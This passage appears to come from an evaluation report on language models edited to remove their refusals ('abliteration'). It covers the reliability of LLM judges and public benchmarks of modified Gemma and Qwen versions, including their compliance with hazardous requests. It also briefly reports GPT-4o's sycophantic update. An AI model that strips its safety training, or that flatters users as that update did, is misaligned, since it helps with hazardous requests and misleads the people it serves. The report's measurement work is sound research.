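Judges from another developer cost far less, but they may refuse to grade. When Russinovich tried Anthropic's Claude Opus models as judges, they graded only 64% of the answers in one attempt and 42% in another, and the ungraded answers tended to be the most harmful. On the answers they graded, they confirmed 62 of 64 fatal verdicts. This is reassuring about those verdicts, but a judge that skips the most harmful answers can't validate a result for the full set. Refusal should be much less of a problem on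 harmless prompts.

The rule for combining judges also affects the error rates. In the TruthfulQA experiment with free-form answers, a reply counted as false only if two judges agreed. Suppose each judge catches 80% of false replies and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, requiring agreement cuts false alarms to 1% but also cuts the catch rate to 64%. Both judges came from one model family, so their errors probably overlapped, and requiring agreement may have lowered both rates by less. Before reading the results, the experimenters also compared the judge with blind human labels and obtained a kappa of 0.61, somewhat higher than in the hazard audit.

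A calibration sample is a set of answers that people label so that an evaluator can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. Each model should have its own sample, because a pooled sample can't show whether the judge's errors differ between models. If the true rates were like those in the audit, estimating the flaw rates among flagged and cleared answers to within 10 points would take about 141 answers per model that experts can decide on. If experts again couldn't decide on 28% of the answers, they would need to read about 196 per model, which would take 39 hours for two models.

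A good LLM judge reduces the human labelling needed, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the required number of correct labels by more than half. Researchers also need human labels to choose a judge. They can't safely rely on reputation, because the best judge in Kohli's panel on one set of sentences was not the best on another.

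In adjudication, another reviewer settles disagreements, so effort goes where it is most obviously needed. In the audit, that reviewer would have had to read 28 disputed answers and the 39 undecided ones, less than half the sample. This would not correct any mistakes on which the evaluators agreed, but also reviewing a random sample of the agreed answers would show how common those mistakes are.

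The easiest remedy is to report each judge's results separately. A reader who sees 1.7% from one judge and 98.3% from another knows that something is wrong with at least one of them, although separate reporting doesn't make either judge more accurate. If every judge finds a loss of similar size, the result is less likely to depend on one judge's biases, though the judges could still share errors. An evaluator should also publish the number of undecided and ungraded answers for each model, because a judge may skip more answers from one model than from another.

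### When only one expert is available

Few people can judge whether a detailed answer about a chemical or biological hazard would work. Researchers also have good reason to limit how many people see such answers, and Russinovich withholds the text of his. Requiring three specialists could therefore leave the judge unchecked.

One expert can still change a conclusion. Without the audit, the only verdicts would have come from language models: the judge, a second model from the same developer, and another developer's models, whose set was incomplete. The expert showed that the judge had cleared many answers it should have flagged and that the measured effect might be twice the true one, which more runs of GPT-4.1 could not have revealed.

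A single expert's verdicts can support a claim of a large difference between two models, especially if the expert judged both models' answers to the same prompts. They are a poor basis for claiming that a modification caused no loss, or that the loss was 4 points rather than 8, because one person's blind spots could account for a difference that small.

When the expert's time is limited, the evaluator should spend most of it on new prompts and divide it equally between the models. The evaluator should also ask for a reason whenever the expert can't decide, because a missing fact, an ambiguous rubric and a question outside the expert's field call for different responses. One expert's labels can't be used to estimate how often experts agree, but a second specialist could label about 40 of the same answers in four hours. If the two agreed on 32 of them, the estimated rate of agreement would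 range from roughly 65% to 90%, which is wide.

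## Modified models in public circulation and degradations found in use

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers modified the models themselves. The modified models that people use come mainly from hobbyists and small companies, who post them online for download. One public catalogue lists more than 15,000 of them by over 3,600 authors. Evidence of how well they work in daily use is scarce, because people run them on their own computers and the original developers can't see what they ask, as Michigan Public explained in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Most of what we know comes from outsiders who downloaded the models and benchmarked them.

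### A popular download and a more careful copy

One independent tester compared the original Qwen3.5-27B with a modified version that had about 216,000 downloads. The MMLU score fell only from 84.4% to 83.8%, but TruthfulQA scores fell much further. On one multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, which counts how often the model rates the best answer as the most probable, the score fell 5.75 points, from 40.3% to 34.5%, or 47 of the 817 questions. On another form, which measures the total probability the model gives to the true answers, the score fell 6.9 points.

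The 5.75-point loss is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error is only about 2.4 points even if we treat the two models' scores as independent. On the same assumption, the MMLU loss is about one and a half standard errors and could be due to chance.

The version's publisher had described it as a crude proof of concept, so the tester suspected careless editing and predicted that this caused about three quarters of the TruthfulQA loss. The tester then made the same kind of edit more carefully and ran all three models in one session. The careful version lost 5.0 points on the first form of the test and 6.2 on the second, compared with 5.75 and 7.0 for the popular version. Its smaller loss was not the result of leaving more refusals in place.

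The tester concluded that about 88% of the loss comes from the edit and 12% from carelessness, but those percentages are too exact. On the first form, the two modified versions' scores differed by six questions, which would be significant under McNemar's test only if the versions had different results on fewer than ten questions. The prediction was clearly wrong, but the data can't show whether care helped a little or not at all. They also can't show that the loss is unavoidable, because both versions used the same general kind of edit and the tester had no randomly edited model as a control.

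The tester suggests that TruthfulQA scores fall because the benchmark's questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to the subjects that models refuse. The drop may also occur partly because the correct answer is sometimes the cautious one. For example, the correct answer to whether juice fasts can detoxify the body is that no scientific evidence shows they do.

### Twenty-three versions of one model

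Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B* compares 23 public versions of a small Google model. Abliterlitics, an open-source project that analyses modified models, chose the versions for popularity and recency and ran the same tests on them as on the original. Nineteen had been modified to remove refusals, and some of these had also been fine-tuned for another purpose. The other four had been modified in other ways.

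One version had almost 800,000 downloads, about 14 times as many as the next most downloaded. The table compares it with the original model and with the version that did best on GSM8K. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. The TruthfulQA row uses the best-answer form.

| Test | Original score | Change in the most downloaded version (pp) | Change in the version with the best GSM8K score (pp) |
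|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.0% | −20.9 | +2.0 |
| IFEval | 86.0% | −14.4 | −3.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.0% | −11.7 | −0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 39.7% | −11.5 | −5.5 |
| GPQA | 33.8% | +4.0 | −4.0 |

The most downloaded version also gave 24 empty answers to 400 hazardous requests, while the original gave none. Abliterlitics calls it the most broken model in the set. Another version lost even more on GSM8K, 26.5 points, but mostly because it put its answers in the wrong format. When the scorer accepted the last number in each reply, that version got 81.0%, the original got 88.0%, and the most downloaded version got 71.0%, the lowest score of all.

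On GPQA, however, the most downloaded version had the highest score of all 24 models, even though it was the version that did worst on arithmetic. Someone who ran only GPQA could have recommended it. The test has only 198 questions, so a gain of 4 points is eight questions, well within chance variation.

### When a modified model beats the original

Of the 23 versions, 16 scored 0.2 to 2.0 points above the original on GSM8K, including 14 of the 19 with refusals removed. (Abliterlitics' summary gives 15, but its table shows 16.) These gains could have several explanations other than the removal of refusals.

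All 16 gains are measured against the same run of the original model, whose score has a standard error of 0.93 points, or about 12 problems. If that run happened to miss a dozen problems that the model usually solves, many of the versions would seem to have improved. Nine of the 16 gains are smaller than the standard error. Two uploads in the set have identical weights, yet their GSM8K scores differed by 0.45 points, so a difference of that size can arise with no change to the model.

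Answer formatting explains part of the rest. On about 14 problems, the original model found the right answer but did not present it as the strict scorer required. Under the more lenient rule, 13 versions beat the original instead of 16, and the version that scored highest under strict scoring leads it by 1.3 points instead of 2.0.

That version solved 27 more problems than the original under the strict rule. By McNemar's test, a net gain of 27 is significant if fewer than about 190 results changed, which is quite possible. But this gain is the largest of 23 differences, and correcting for that many comparisons lowers the limit to about 77. Abliterlitics does not report how many results changed, so we can't tell whether the gain is real.

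Abliterlitics suggests that removing refusals shortens a model's reasoning. The published reply lengths give this little support. Of the 16 versions that improved, eight wrote shorter GSM8K replies than the original on average and eight wrote longer ones, including the version that improved most. These lengths may leave out hidden reasoning, so they don't rule out the explanation. Another possible explanation for the gains is that publishers tried several edits and uploaded the one that tested best.

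A model that really improved on GSM8K could still have become worse at other tasks. Of the 16 versions that scored higher on GSM8K, 15 scored lower than the original on IFEval and one tied. All 23 versions scored lower on TruthfulQA, by an average of 5.2 points among the 19 with refusals removed and 2.1 among the other four. The drop on TruthfulQA fits the results for Qwen3.5-27B and for the models in the 2024 study of refusal ablation, and it is the most consistent loss in any of the public tests.

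### Unfinished answers and a user's complaint

Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 12B Unified* tested 12 versions of a larger model. One version's GSM8K score fell from 82.0% to 53.1%. It left 504 of the 1,319 problems unanswered because it kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens, while the original left 100 unanswered. On the problems each model finished, the modified version scored 86.0% and the original scored 88.7%.

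Abliterlitics treats the 2.7 points as the true loss of capability and the rest as a failure to stop reasoning. That probably understates the damage because, as with the jailbreak tax, the two percentages cover different problems, and the modified version may have finished an easier set. In the extreme case, where every problem the original got wrong or left unfinished is among those 504, the original would have scored 100% on the remaining 815, and the loss would be 14 points.

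The same version also lost 22.4 points on MMLU-Pro. In that test, the evaluator compared the probabilities the model gave the answer options, without having it write any reasoning, so endless reasoning can't explain the loss.

Abliterlitics also tested a Reddit user's complaint that one family of modified models had been "socially lobotomized". The badly damaged versions' scores fell about four to five times as much on academic questions as on tests of everyday common sense, so Abliterlitics considers the complaint refuted.

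The evidence is too weak for that, because all the everyday tests were multiple-choice, and a model can pick the sensible ending to a story but still misread the mood of a conversation. One version from the model family the user complained about lost 16.9 points on a test of detecting sarcasm, although its average on the everyday tests fell by less than a point. A fairer test would ask reviewers to compare pairs of replies to messages that call for tact or humour, without knowing which model wrote each reply. The complaint is no stronger as evidence, since it is one person's impression of models they knew had been modified.

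### Public fine-tunes made for other purposes

*Safety Direction Adapter* reports average losses of 9.5 points for small Llama models and 9.2 for small Qwen models, but these losses come mostly from models fine-tuned for purposes other than removing refusals. Only one of the eight Llama models had the stated purpose of removing refusals, and it lost 1.9 points, about one standard error if the two scores are independent.

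One of the other seven is Meta's own model from before instruction training, rather than a fine-tuned version of the released assistant. It scored 13.5 points lower than the assistant. Without it, the Llama average is 9.0. In the Qwen group, the losses ranged from 0.6 points for a model trained to use software tools to 16.9 for one trained to write code.

The original Llama model averaged 16.9% on the two capability tests, MMLU and a set of hard reasoning problems, and the researchers consider scores this low a weak measure of side effects. They also tested larger models from both families, whose originals scored 36.5% and 51.4%. Four fine-tuned versions of the larger Llama lost 13.4 points on average, and four of the larger Qwen lost 8.5, so large losses are not limited to the smallest models.

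Some of the loss may come from the test conditions. *Safety Direction Adapter* uses the same general instructions for every model, which keeps the comparison uniform but may disadvantage a model trained with different ones. The researchers chose the small models from about 1,800 public derivatives of the two originals, partly for their documentation. They warn that the averages describe the models in the study, not public fine-tunes in general.

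### What publishers and sellers claim

Publishers often make broad claims about retained quality based on very little testing. The publisher of one modified 9-billion-parameter model claims on its web page that the model "retains full capability across standard tasks", and supports this with a table of sample prompts and its own judgment of the quality of each answer. The publisher also claims better reasoning, coding and knowledge than a rival modified model, on the grounds that the rival has only 7 billion parameters. Both claims could be true, but neither is based on a before-and-after score or a blind comparison.

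A small edit to remove refusals can do considerable damage to a model's capabilities. Abliterlitics found that one modified version of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, in which the publisher had changed fewer than 2% of the blocks of weights, lost 14.3 points on TruthfulQA and 8.1 on GPQA. It also left 24% of the GSM8K problems unfinished, compared with 7.6% for the original. In *what is abliteration*, an explanation of refusal ablation under its popular name, a company that sells access to modified models calls its type of edit "minimal, surgical", which describes the size of the change rather than its effect on the model's answers. The Gemma result is not a test of the company's own models.

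Some publishers report a KL divergence, which outsiders can check. Abliterlitics measured it again for ten versions of the smaller Gemma model. One publisher had reported 0.0006, but the new measurement was 0.0536, about 89 times higher. The other nine published figures were higher than the new measurements, by factors of about 3 to 33. Abliterlitics attributes the gaps mainly to different prompts and methods of calculation. Comparing the published figures would therefore have revealed little about which model had changed most.

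Independent testers make mistakes too. In the first comparison, 108 of the original model's 400 answers to hazardous requests initially came back empty because the software had failed without an error message. Outdated data made one KL divergence appear about 600 times too large. Abliterlitics found and corrected both errors and published an account of them. But one project chose the models, ran the tests and interpreted the results for both Gemma comparisons, so someone else needs to confirm the results.

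### Faults that users noticed first

Two accounts from large developers show how a company's own tests can miss a widespread fault. They are only analogies for collateral capability loss, because neither company had removed safety training.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI reported the following month that the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It relied on the favourable results in deciding to release the update, then withdrew it within days.

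The testers had noticed something that the metrics didn't measure. An evaluator who hears that a modified model "feels off" can test this impression with a blind comparison on the kind of prompt that caused it, and weigh the result against the scores.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that faults in the systems that run its Claude models, not a change to the models' training, had made their answers worse. Users had complained for several weeks before the company traced the problem to three overlapping faults, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Anthropic's regular evaluations missed the decline, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. The faults also affected different users at different times, which made the complaints look inconsistent.

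A score based only on final answers can miss errors that a model corrects along the way but a user still has to read. The Anthropic case also shows that bad answers don't always come from the weights. Anthropic's users could get worse replies because of the servers, and someone running a modified model at home could get them because of faulty software or an incorrect chat template.

### What outsiders cannot tell

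An outsider who downloads a modified model seldom knows exactly what its publisher did to it, and the model's description may be misleading. The description of one of the 23 Gemma versions suggested that its refusals were gone, but it complied with exactly as many hazardous requests as the original. If such a model keeps its benchmark scores, this isn't evidence that refusals can be removed without damage.

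The number of models in a comparison can also overstate the evidence. Besides the two Gemma uploads with identical weights, another two versions were almost identical, so the 23 versions represent at most 21 distinct modifications. Publishers decide what to upload, and testers tend to choose models that are popular or well documented. Comparisons therefore miss failed edits that nobody published, but can include a badly damaged model because it attracted publicity.

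Some downloads are faulty for reasons unrelated to capability. Seven of the 23 uploads lacked some of their weights, and six of the 12 larger models had broken configuration files. Abliterlitics had to repair them before testing to measure the effect of the modification, so its scores are for the repaired models. The files as published might work less well or not run at all.

Complaints are even harder to interpret. A model with 800,000 downloads will probably attract more complaints than one with 8,000, even if it is better. Satisfied users rarely write about their experience. Those who complain usually know the model is modified, so they may blame the modification for a mistake the original would also have made. Users who have both the original and the modified model can check their impressions with a small blind test.
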